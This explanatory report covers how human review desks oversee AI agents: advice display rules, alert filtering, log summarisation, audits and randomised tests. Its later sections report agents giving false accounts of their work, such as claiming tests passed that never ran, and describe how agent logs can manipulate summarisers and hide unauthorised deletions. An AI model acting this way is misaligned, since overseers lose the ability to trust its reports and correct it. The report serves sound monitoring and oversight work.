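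With larger budgets, however, errors in the estimated VoI led the rule to show harmful predictions too, and accuracy fell slightly below what it was when no predictions were shown. Giacchetta and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the rule can be than never showing advice, but the limit depends on how accurate the estimates are.

### Why the desk has to show the advice at random first

A reviewer can't judge the same alert for the first time both with and without advice, so the desk has to compare different decisions. The comparison is misleading if the alerts with advice differ from those without it. Suppose reviewers on the invented desk open the advice only for deleted files, where it prevents 12 errors a day. The advice still looks harmful, because reviewers make errors on 28% of alerts with advice and about 22% of alerts without it.

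If software chooses at random which alerts include the advice, the two sets of alerts will be alike on average. Random display also ensures that every type of alert appears both with and without the advice, which the desk needs to estimate both r₀ and r₁. The reviewers in the two conditions must also be comparable. Even then, a reviewer may learn something from the advice on one alert and apply it to the next. Giacchetta and colleagues have to assume that this does not happen.

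They then tested the rule on 545 new participants in two studies, one with emails and the other with blurred or noisy images. Each person classified 20 items. For some participants, the rule determined when a model's prediction appeared, while others requested predictions themselves. Predictions were available for at most 6 or 14 items. For images, the prediction was a short list of likely categories, and choosing any of them counted as following the prediction.

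| Task | How the advice appeared | Accuracy | Share of advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| images | by the rule | 80% | 91% |
| images | on request | 77% | 93% |
| emails | by the rule | 82% | 85% |
| emails | on request | 83% | 96% |

The rule did better than the participants' own choices on images, but the difference on emails was far from significant. Giacchetta and colleagues suspect that people are less willing to follow advice they did not ask for. If participants had always accepted the email predictions the rule showed them, they would have been right 85% of the time. That is significantly better than the 82% they achieved, but not significantly better than the 83% achieved by people who requested advice.

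The studies were not designed to establish why people followed the advice less. People who request a prediction have often just realised that they don't know the answer, so they would be readier to accept the prediction anyway. Neither study had a group that always saw predictions or one that never did, so the advantage over those two policies rests on earlier judgements. Still, the email result is a reason to let experienced reviewers request advice and to see how they do before building a rule. A limit on requests may stop them from opening the advice every time just because it is available, as some people did in the railway experiment.

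### People react to advice that is missing

Withholding bad advice does not necessarily lead people to the decisions they would have made alone. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians to read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decide whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these.

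Every clinician judged three patients alone and then six with an AI model. For three of the six, at least one of the model's predictions was potentially harmful. One group saw all the predictions. For the other group, the screen replaced the potentially harmful ones with the message "the model defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. They also withheld some correct predictions (about 11% of those withheld), since no real filter would be perfect. The results below cover only the conditions for which the model's prediction was potentially harmful.

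| Measure | Alone | Inaccurate advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice removed almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly different from the 62% that clinicians achieved alone, but the rise in missed treatments was significant. In acute respiratory failure, missing a needed treatment may do more harm than giving an unneeded one. A miss is also worse on the invented desk, where it counts ten times as much as a wrong stop.

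The likely reason is that people treat a blank space as information. Sometimes they are right, because a blank from a model that has checked the session is some evidence that the session is harmless, as with the yes/no aids described earlier. But if the desk left the space blank because it had used up its budget, the blank is no evidence either way. A reviewer who can't tell these two blanks apart will become too lenient.

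A desk can use different labels for "checked, no violation found" and "not checked". This is easy but may not be enough. Clinicians in the withholding group had to confirm before continuing that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", but they still missed more treatments. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have taken the message to mean there was no diagnosis, or that the conditions still on the screen came to mind more easily.

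Experience with such tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one in their practice, and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the experienced group also contained more physicians and older people. The clinicians judged written cases, and they all did the ones without AI first, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison.

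Hiding the whole panel may work better than leaving one part of it blank. Jabbour and colleagues cite a wildlife conservation experiment by Bondi and others in which people saw either all of an AI's output or none of it, and withholding it did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. But the tasks differed so much that how the output was displayed may not explain the contrast.

The finding also affects how a desk should calculate VoI(x). Giacchetta and colleagues estimated r₀ from people who had no AI assistance at all. If a visible gap changes what reviewers do, the desk has to measure r₀ on alerts where reviewers could see that it had withheld the advice. Otherwise it will overestimate how well reviewers do without advice and withhold it too often.

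### Let software decide the cases it is sure of

If reviewers add little to some cases, the desk could let the AI decide those and send the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) shows how to design such a system from a single curve, V(p). Here p is the AI's estimate of the probability that a statement is true, and V(p) is the share of correct answers from people who see that estimate. The estimates must be calibrated, so that 70% of statements rated 0.7 are true. The AI alone is then right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Where this exceeds V(p), the desk gets more correct answers by letting the AI decide alone.

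The shape of the curve also determines how much detail to show. Suppose people are right 70% of the time when they see 0.5, 72% when they see 0.7, and 84% when they see 0.9. If half the cases are at 0.5 and half at 0.9, people are right 77% of the time on average when shown the exact numbers, but only 72% when shown 0.7 for every case. Exact numbers are better whenever V curves upwards like this.

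Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in an online fact-checking experiment and found that it did curve upwards. When the AI was confident, people did worse than they would have by following it, mainly because they trusted their own information too much. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight.

The researchers then used the curve to predict the accuracy of five policies and tested the predictions in a second experiment. Their plan for the experiment, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 people to assess eight claims under each policy. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

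The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest along with its estimate, though leaving out the estimate made no significant difference. When people had to decide every case, however, showing the estimate was significantly better than showing nothing, and a signal with three levels worked about as well as the exact number.

An earlier experiment with radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion: the best design gives each case to a person or to the AI, and rarely to a person with the AI's help, unless people can learn to avoid their mistakes in combining the AI's advice with their own judgment.

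The AI in the fact-checking experiment was GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal and colleagues later combined their curve with estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. The best design then gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the cases, and it was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this without testing anyone again, so the result depends on the curve staying the same.

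The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the estimate they see, not on the policy for choosing which estimates to show. Amin and colleagues object that this typically fails when the person's information and the AI's are related in ways that the true answer does not explain. For example, a reviewer may judge alerts scored 0.3 accurately when the detector has overlooked the user's request, but poorly when she and the detector have both misread the same command. A policy that changes the mix of these cases also changes her accuracy, even though she sees the same score.

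The second experiment is good evidence that this problem was small in fact-checking. The problem is likely to be larger at a desk where people and software read the same trace, so such a desk should test its chosen policy instead of relying on the predicted accuracy.

A desk also has to compare losses instead of counting correct answers. The invented desk's reviewers miss 40% of true alerts and wrongly stop 23% of harmless sessions. If those rates are the same for every alert and a miss counts ten times as much as a wrong stop, the desk would lose least by automatically closing alerts that are less than about 4% likely to be true, automatically stopping sessions when that likelihood is above about 16%, and sending the rest to reviewers. Better reviewers would widen the range of alerts worth sending to them. Managers who are unwilling to stop sessions automatically can still use the 4% limit.

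### Audit what the filter removes

Nobody reads the sessions a filter removes, so a desk can't tell from its ordinary records which problems were in them. To find out, the desk has to read a random sample of those sessions thoroughly.

Suppose the desk moves the threshold from a false-alarm rate of 5% to 2%. This removes 310 alerts a day, of which about 13 (4%) should be true. With the reading times assumed earlier, the change is worthwhile if fewer than about 21 (7%) of the removed alerts are true. If someone reads five removed alerts a day for 60 working days, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points, just enough to tell 4% from 7%. The desk should choose the limit on true alerts beforehand, so that nobody can explain away a bad result.

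Sessions that the detector never flagged are much harder to audit, because only 20 of the 9,425 contain a problem. A random sample of 300 would more likely than not contain none of them, and the detector could still be missing as many as 94 problems a day. This is because the usual 95% upper limit on the problem rate, after finding no problems in n cases, is about 3/n, which is 1% here.

Reading more of the sessions just below the threshold makes the audit more efficient. If the detector's scores follow the assumed distributions, about 500 of the unflagged sessions would become alerts at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and these contain 9 of the 20 missed problems. The desk can sample this band heavily and the rest lightly, then correct for the difference:

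estimated missed problems = Σ (sessions in the band × share of its sample with a problem)

The sum covers all the bands. The lowest scores still need to be sampled, because a new kind of problem that the detector can't recognise will probably score low.

The audit readers need more time than they have for ordinary alerts, or they will miss many of the same problems. If seeded cases show that they recognise 90% of problems, the desk should divide its estimate by 0.9 to account for the ones they miss. Where possible, the desk should also hide from them whether the filter removed a session, since they may read a session less carefully if they know.

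Reviewers' past decisions are a poor substitute for such readings. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a system that automatically closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' actions, and lists it among systems with low rates of missed alerts. On the invented desk, a filter trained this way would learn from the 32 true alerts that reviewers wrongly dismiss each day. If the desk then checked the filter against the same reviewers' decisions, it would count each repeated mistake as correct.

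In the nuclear experiment, operators with the low-priority screen could see what the system had removed, which served as an informal audit. They found nothing important there in any of the 16 scenarios. But if those scenarios were a random sample of possible faults, the result would still be consistent with losing something important in about one fault in six.

A rule for showing advice needs a similar check, because reviewers may learn to use the advice better or stop reading it. The desk can ignore the rule on a random 5% of alerts, about 29 a day, and show or hide the advice at random. If reviewers start to do better with the advice on routine clean-ups, only these alerts will show the change.

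## Summarise long logs without hiding the errors

A bad summary can be harder to notice than a bad filter. A filter removes whole cases from the queue, but a summary removes only detail, so the reviewer still opens the alert and records a decision. Suppose one of the invented desk's agents takes 400 steps to tidy a project and, in step 260, deletes a folder the user wanted to keep. The summary "The agent reorganised the project and ran the tests" may describe the other 399 steps accurately. A reviewer who reads only this summary will probably close the alert, and the desk's records will show that someone reviewed the session.

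Reviewers also overlook things in full traces, so the desk has to compare how often they miss the decisive step when reading the full trace with how often the summary omits it.

### How often the summary must keep the decisive step

Suppose that in the desk's longest sessions, reviewers find the decisive step in the full log half the time. With a summary, they find it 90% of the time if the summary includes it. If the summary omits it, they find it only 5% of the time, when something else prompts them to open the log. If the summary keeps the decisive step in a share k of problem sessions, the share of problems that reviewers find is

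0.9k + 0.05(1 − k)

This is more than half only if k is above 0.53. Before counting any time saved, the summary must therefore keep the decisive step in more than 53% of these sessions. For other desks,

share it must keep = (found in full log − found if omitted) / (found if kept − found if omitted)

| Found in the full log | Found if the summary keeps it | Found if the summary omits it | Share the summary must keep |
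|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 5% | 53% |
| 60% | 90% | 5% | 65% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% | 30% | 33% |

The second row uses the rate for the whole invented desk, where reviewers recognise 60% of true alerts. In the third row, they read the summary less carefully. In the last row, they open the log much more readily when a summary seems incomplete, which makes omissions less harmful but takes time.

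Using the time saved to read full traces can greatly reduce how often summaries need to keep the decisive step. If each summary takes a minute to read, reviewers can read all 575 and have 865 minutes left, enough for 346 full traces at 2.5 minutes each. Suppose they pick these at random from the sessions they would otherwise let run, and wrongly stop 23% of harmless sessions at each reading. They would still find 48 problems a day if the summary kept the decisive step in only about 23% of problem sessions, instead of 65%. They would also stop about 70 more harmless sessions, because many sessions could be wrongly stopped at either of two readings. If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrong stop, the desk breaks even when the summary keeps the decisive step in about 41% of problem sessions.

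This assumes that steps missing from the summary are no harder to find in the trace than other steps, and that reviewers use the spare time to read traces.

A desk can estimate k before showing anyone a summary. It takes past sessions with known problems, has the software summarise them, and counts how many summaries include the decisive step. If 64 of 80 do, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This estimate will probably be too high, because the desk knows mainly about problems that reviewers found.

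### Summaries of summaries

Some problems are visible only across many sessions. A request to click a button on a website could be part of a software test or of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025), Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how the AI company Anthropic looks for such problems when customers use its Claude models to operate computers.

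A language model first summarises each interaction, meaning everything the monitored model received and produced in reply. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) and include images. The summary is a few hundred tokens long and describes what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.

A model can read hundreds of these summaries at once, so in the second stage it summarises a whole set, usually all from one user. It breaks down the types of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions for a person to check. It also assigns one of several levels of harm, which its instructions define with examples. Anthropic uses this level to choose what its staff review.

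The model also has instructions to flag clearly harmful behaviour that the definitions don't cover. For example, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

A team that supervises agents could extend this to three levels by summarising groups of actions, then sessions, then all of one user's sessions. The last summary can include evidence that no single trace contains, so it could help even a reviewer who reads every trace perfectly. But each level might also drop the decisive step. If each level keeps it 80% of the time, independently of the others, the step remains after two levels in 64% of cases and after three in 51%, just below the 53% required in the earlier example.

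To evaluate the first stage, Anthropic's staff compared summaries with the original interactions, some from real use and some from deliberate tests of the system. They rated 96% of the summaries at least mostly accurate and 98% at least mostly complete. The summaries came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the figures are dated.

High average completeness is only weak evidence that a summary will keep the decisive step. On the invented desk, 2% of the day's 10,000 sessions would be 200, twice the number that contain a problem. Sumers and colleagues don't give separate ratings for harmful and harmless interactions. If most of the sample was harmless, a summariser could score very well while often omitting violations.

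The evaluation of the second stage was less direct. Reviewers first read the summary of a user's activity. If they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, they read the interactions it cited and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues report that the summaries were highly reliable, but give no figure. Reviewers can catch a summary that wrongly indicates a violation this way, but they will rarely catch one that makes a harmful user look harmless, because they stop reading when the summary doesn't indicate a violation. Sumers and colleagues did not test whether reviewers made better decisions with the summaries than without them.

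### What language models leave out

Much of the evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where clinicians already use language models to summarise patient records. In *OmitEHR* (2026), Lin, Welch and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, summarise 25 hospital stays. For each stay, their software picked ten sentences from the original notes that seemed to be important and missing from the summary. Two clinicians independently judged whether each was a meaningful omission.

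On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten, and both confirmed 2.8. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both confirmed at least one. The clinicians saw each sentence with a short background written by a language model, which may have influenced them. The researchers also included no sentences that the summaries did cover, so it is unknown how often the clinicians would have called those omissions too. However, the software may have missed some omissions. The two clinicians agreed on only half of the omissions that either confirmed, so a desk's reviewers may also disagree about what a summary should contain.

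Earlier results were similar. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected physicians' comments on 147 summaries. Of these comments, 46 were about missing information and 5 were about invented or wrong information. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only a few notes at a time, so newer systems may omit less. One of the wrong summaries mentioned a patient's heart valve disease but described it as moderate, when the cardiologist had recorded it as severe.

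Summaries written by people have flaws too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries of simulated patient records. They found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in the clinicians', and gave the AI's summary the higher overall rating in 25 of 70 cases. A desk whose reviewers already write summaries for each other should therefore compare the software's summaries with those, not with a perfect one.

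Omissions are unlikely to be random. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI tools that write up consultations most often omitted patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms that patients reported themselves. A summariser of agent logs might similarly keep the edits but drop the user's remark that a certain folder was off limits. The desk should therefore estimate k separately for each type of problem.

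Summaries can also broaden a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They checked whether each summary dropped a quantity, turned a past result into a present-tense claim, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for expert writers summarising the same research.

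Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made broad conclusions more likely. Minimizing the randomness of their output reduced the odds of such conclusions by 76%. The models differed widely, and the summaries by three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models date from 2023 to early 2025, so a desk should test the model it uses. Broad claims are not always wrong. But if an agent ran 3 of 12 tests and those passed, "the tests pass" leaves out the nine tests that were not run, which a reviewer needs to know about.

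Omissions are harder to detect automatically than false claims. Software can compare each claim in a summary with the log, but a missing fact leaves no text in the summary to check. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to detect omissions indirectly. They replaced one fact in the source with another of the same type and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the existing summary. If the summary depends on the fact, that probability should change.

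They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, each with one summary that covered the fact and one that omitted it. After they adjusted for harmless rewording, the method scored between 0.59 and 0.62 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is too weak for a monitoring desk to rely on.

Lin and colleagues had more success by first working out what a summary should include. They trained a model on 3,500 past hospital stays to predict which sentences in the notes clinicians would cover in their own summaries. For a new stay, a language model checks whether the AI's summary covers the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and the software shows any that are missing. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most about 13 cents per summary. A desk with a large archive of incident reports could try the same with the steps that past investigators cited. The method would still be poor at recognising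 kinds of problem that nobody had written about.

### Decisions from summaries

A summary with gaps may still help people decide, so the stronger test is to have people use it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight heart-failure patients. For some patients, the physicians had only the medical record, and for the others they also had a summary that listed its source notes.

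The physicians were right 86.7% of the time with the summary and 88.1% without it. They took 9.5 minutes per patient with it and 10.3 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even so, all eight physicians said they would probably use such summaries, and seven expected to save time. They answered 69.5% of the questions from the summary alone.

Physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished sooner. This doesn't show that the summary saved them time, because they chose when to use it and may have chosen easier patients. With only eight physicians, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

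These physicians had a list of questions, and the researchers built the summaries from a template for heart failure. A reviewer on a monitoring desk often doesn't know what kind of violation to look for. She can't tell that a summary leaves out the answer to a question she hasn't thought of, so omissions will probably harm her decisions more than they harmed the physicians'.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

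*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. They used Magentic-UI, an interface that shows an agent's plan, actions and screenshots, with summaries of groups of steps.

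In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it. Among completed attempts, person and agent together got 1 of 9 food orders wrong, 5 of 10 recipe lists, and 10 of 12 calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. Participants complained that the logs were long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

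For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a written explanation with phrases that linked to screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and showed the agent's assumptions. Participants judged whether finished answers were correct, and they always had access to the full trace.

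| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| explanation with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

The list of requirements did best, but the evidence for it is weak. Each display had its own three tasks, so the list's tasks may have been easier. The percentages of wrong answers recognised correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so the best and worst displays differ by only six judgements. Participants using the list also took longer and consulted the full trace more often, eight times compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. The list may have left them unsure, so they checked more and found more errors.

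When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent went to the right website and looked up a price, but a step in a sensible sequence can still fail.

The third study tested a combined interface with 12 new participants. The interface marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, and linked requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface, and half the answers were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two conditions. They reported the differences as Hedges' g, the measure used earlier to compare people with and without AI.

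| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The 41-second saving applies only to errors that participants found. Across all answers they saved 12 seconds, and the intervals for both savings include zero. The new interface doesn't seem to have helped them find more errors. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small rise in accuracy came from two correct answers that they wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace.

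Of these effects, only the rise in confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it does so narrowly. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the column of green ticks contributed to the rise. They had prepared the list by hand from the agent's trace, so any requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met also got a tick. Reviewers should read a tick as the agent's own report that it met the requirement.

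A desk can draw only limited conclusions from the study. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference in performance between the two interfaces. Software that prepared the lists could make mistakes that the researchers did not. The tasks were questions with a right answer, whereas a reviewer on the invented desk has to decide whether an action was authorised.

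### When the agent writes its own summary

Coding agents usually finish with a message about what they did. A desk could use this message instead of producing a separate summary, but it comes from the agent under review. An agent that misunderstood its permissions will probably not mention that it exceeded them, and one that is concealing something has a reason to leave it out. So the message may omit the decisive step most often in the sessions where the desk needs to see it.

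Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions. They compared each agent's final report with the log of its actions, which the surrounding software records automatically. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. They also had a language model try to list the types of action in the log from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items.

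The figure of one in eleven mostly reflects how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. Four claims could therefore match at most 7% of 59 actions, even if one claim accurately described a dozen edits. The study did not measure whether the unmentioned actions were important, and many would have been routine, such as opening a file.

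The reports left out about the same share of actions whether or not the session went well. The share was only 1.6 percentage points higher when developers later changed or removed the agent's code, so a reviewer can't treat a sparse report as a sign of trouble.

Some claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the text of the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contains no such command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. They used a language model to decide whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed poorly with their own reading of 99 claims (a kappa of 0.19). The model accepted 67% of these claims and the human reader only 36%. Simple matching rules couldn't settle any of the 99, so neither figure applies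 to agents' claims in general.

The researchers also tested whether reports follow the agent's original plan instead of what it did. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

drift = share of the report's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

where the matching actions have to be in the same order. Drift increased as the log departed from the plan (a correlation of 0.55). Where the two differed most, reports typically resembled the plan more closely than the log.

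Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. If every planned step appears in the log in the right order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log, so drift can't be positive. The resemblance to abandoned plans is better evidence, because the definitions don't guarantee it. That finding comes from the 2,327 sessions in which the researchers could compare a plan, a log and a report. Most sessions in the collection came from a single coding tool.

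If the finding holds more widely, an agent that planned to ask before deleting a folder but didn't may write its report as if it had. A separate summariser could repeat the mistake if it relies on the agent's commentary. The desk should instruct the summariser to base statements about what happened on the recorded actions, and to label the agent's explanations as the agent's own. The trace may also contain text that manipulates the summariser, and Anthropic keeps its summariser's exact instructions secret to reduce this risk.

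### Build a summary that reviewers can check

The three studies of the web-browsing agent give some reason to organise a summary by requirement. For the invented desk, the requirements would come from the user's request and the agent's permissions, and the summary would list the assumptions the agent made where these were unclear. But some participants found the list hard to follow without the sequence of events, so the summary should also include a short outline of the main steps.

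A list of requirements covers only the rules somebody thought of. To catch other problems, the desk can add steps that match nothing in the request or the agent's plan. It can also have software copy every irreversible command from the log, even if the summariser would leave it out. In the coding sessions, only 0.3% of actions matched a pattern for such commands, or about one for every five sessions. A list this short takes almost no time to read, and it would have included the folder deletion in step 260 if the agent's command matched the pattern.

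The summary should also state what the summariser looked for and did not find. Several participants in the second study wanted this, and one ranked the list of requirements first because the other displays made results look certain without good reason. "The agent reports that the tests pass, but the log contains no test run" is much more useful than either half alone. The desk should distinguish "not found" from "contradicted", since a missing permission record may only mean that the software failed to load it.

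Each claim in a summary needs a link to the part of the log that supports it. Physicians valued the references that Verma and colleagues put at the end of their summaries, but wanted to see a source without scrolling to the bottom. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking a claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. An edit meant to fix a bug doesn't show that the bug is gone, but a later test might.

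Linking each claim in a summary to the log makes false claims easier to catch but does little to reveal omissions, because every link can be correct even when the summary leaves out the decisive step. A display could therefore also mark the parts of the log that no claim refers to. Reviewers could then check unmentioned steps that changed files or sent data, and skip those where the agent only read documentation.

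The review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that summaries identify their sources and dates, separate recorded facts from the model's interpretation, and leave the original record accessible. Because summaries tend to broaden claims, a desk should also keep quantities and the past tense, as in "3 of 12 tests passed at 14:05". The desk can also automatically check that numbers, file names and commands in the summary match the log exactly, which is more dependable than asking the model to be accurate.

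The random audits described earlier should include the full logs of sessions whose summaries look harmless. Suppose the invented desk's summaries keep the decisive step in 80% of problem sessions and reviewers read nothing else. Each day they would find about 58 of the 80 problems and miss the other 22, which would be among the roughly 400 sessions they let run. Reading five of those sessions in full every day for 60 working days should turn up about 16 missed problems, if the readers overlook nothing.

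Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate of k, which the desk can get with less work from past problems and seeded cases. But the sixteen cases can include kinds of problem the desk didn't know about. The reader should go through the log before seeing the summary, then note whether the summary omitted the decisive step or the reviewer overlooked it. If the summary omitted it, the desk should change what the summariser keeps, but if the reviewer overlooked it, a longer summary would probably make things worse.

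## Test whether the added information helped

The calculations and experiments described so far can give a desk good reason to try a panel, but they can't establish that its own reviewers decide better with the panel. To find out, the desk has to show it on some alerts, withhold it on others, and compare the results.

Managers should first write down the decision that depends on the test. Suppose the invented desk is choosing whether to keep a panel that lists each agent's permissions. As before, it loses 10 units for each miss and 1 for each wrong stop. The desk will keep the panel only if its three reviewers lose fewer units a day with it, including losses from alerts they no longer have time to read. Without a rule set in advance, managers can choose whichever measure looks best afterwards. If the panel had no effect on six independent measures, there would still be about a one in four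 chance that at least one showed a difference at the 5% level.

### Choose the comparison

The desk needs to compare how well reviewers do with the panel to how well they do without it, and to how well the software would do alone. The first comparison shows whether the panel helps reviewers, and the second shows whether the desk should leave these decisions to people at all. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues described earlier, people with an AI's help did worse than the AI alone in 150 of 315 comparisons of accuracy on decision tasks.

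The desk can test the software without giving it any authority by recording what the software would have decided about each test case. A permissions list doesn't produce a decision, but a simple rule such as "stop every session with an unlisted action" can supply one.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, made all three comparisons in a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each hearing, a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In randomly selected cases, the judge also received a risk assessment with a recommendation. In interim data from 1,891 cases, the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. The assessment alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would not have offended.

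A court can observe what people do after release on a signature, but not what those who received cash bail would have done without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that random assignment still lets researchers estimate the difference in error rates between the two conditions, even without knowing either error rate.

When a reviewer on the invented desk stops a session, someone asks the user whether the action was authorised, but nobody checks the sessions that reviewers let run. Suppose software shows the panel on a random half of the alerts for ten days, so each condition has 2,875 alerts. Without the panel, reviewers find 240 problems and stop 569 harmless sessions. With it, they find 300 problems and stop 619 harmless sessions. The desk still doesn't know how many problems they missed in either condition. But the two halves should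 contain about the same number of problems, so if reviewers found 60 more with the panel, they also missed about 60 fewer. The panel therefore saved about 550 units.

This reasoning requires that the panel affect the outcome only through the reviewer's decision. If reviewers told users what the panel contained, and some users then cancelled their sessions, the comparison would be invalid.

### Randomise by case, by reviewer or by shift

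In most tests, software should choose at random for each alert whether to show the panel. Every reviewer then works both with and without the panel on the same days, so a difference in skill between reviewers can't be mistaken for an effect of the panel.

Randomising by case works poorly when reviewers learn from the panel. After seeing the permissions for a few deleted folders, a reviewer may start to look them up herself when the panel is missing. She then improves both with and without the panel, so the test underestimates its benefit. The desk can avoid this by giving the panel to some reviewers and not to others, but this requires a fairly large team. With three reviewers, the result would depend mostly on which of them received the panel.

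Randomising by case can also hide how much the panel slows reviewers down. If the panel takes a minute to read, reviewers get through fewer alerts, and the unread ones come from both conditions. The panel may then look good on the alerts that reviewers open even though the desk finds fewer problems overall, as in the earlier example where recognition rose to 75% but the number of problems found fell from 48 to 43. To detect this, the desk should switch the panel on or off for everyone for a whole shift. It can pair neighbouring days and toss a coin to decide which day in each pair has the panel.

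Comparing whole shifts is slow. If the number of problems found each day varies only by chance, the desk needs about 29 days in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 48 to 43 a day. It will need more days if problems come in clusters, as they often do in an attack.

Effects can also carry over from one shift to the next. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013), screeners searched several sets of X-ray images for banned objects. According to Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they found more in a set with many threats, and the improvement carried over when threats became rare again. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that such effects wear off within a few dozen images.

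A reviewer on the invented desk reads a few dozen alerts in about two hours, so the desk could exclude the first two hours of each shift from the analysis. Excluding them won't help if reviewers have learned a lasting habit from the panel. The desk can detect such learning by starting half of the reviewers with the panel and half without it. If those who start with the panel still do better after losing it than the others did before they had it, the desk should use only the data from the first period.

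### Measure each kind of mistake separately

Overall accuracy can improve while reviewers find fewer problems. Suppose a panel full of harmless details makes reviewers less likely to suspect a session. The table compares a day's results.

| Measure | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts recognised | 48 of 80 (60%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| Harmless sessions stopped | 114 of 495 (23%) | 65 of 495 (13%) |
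| Correct decisions over all 10,000 sessions | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Reviewers' d' | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reviewers' criterion | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Loss on the alerts | 434 units | 505 units |

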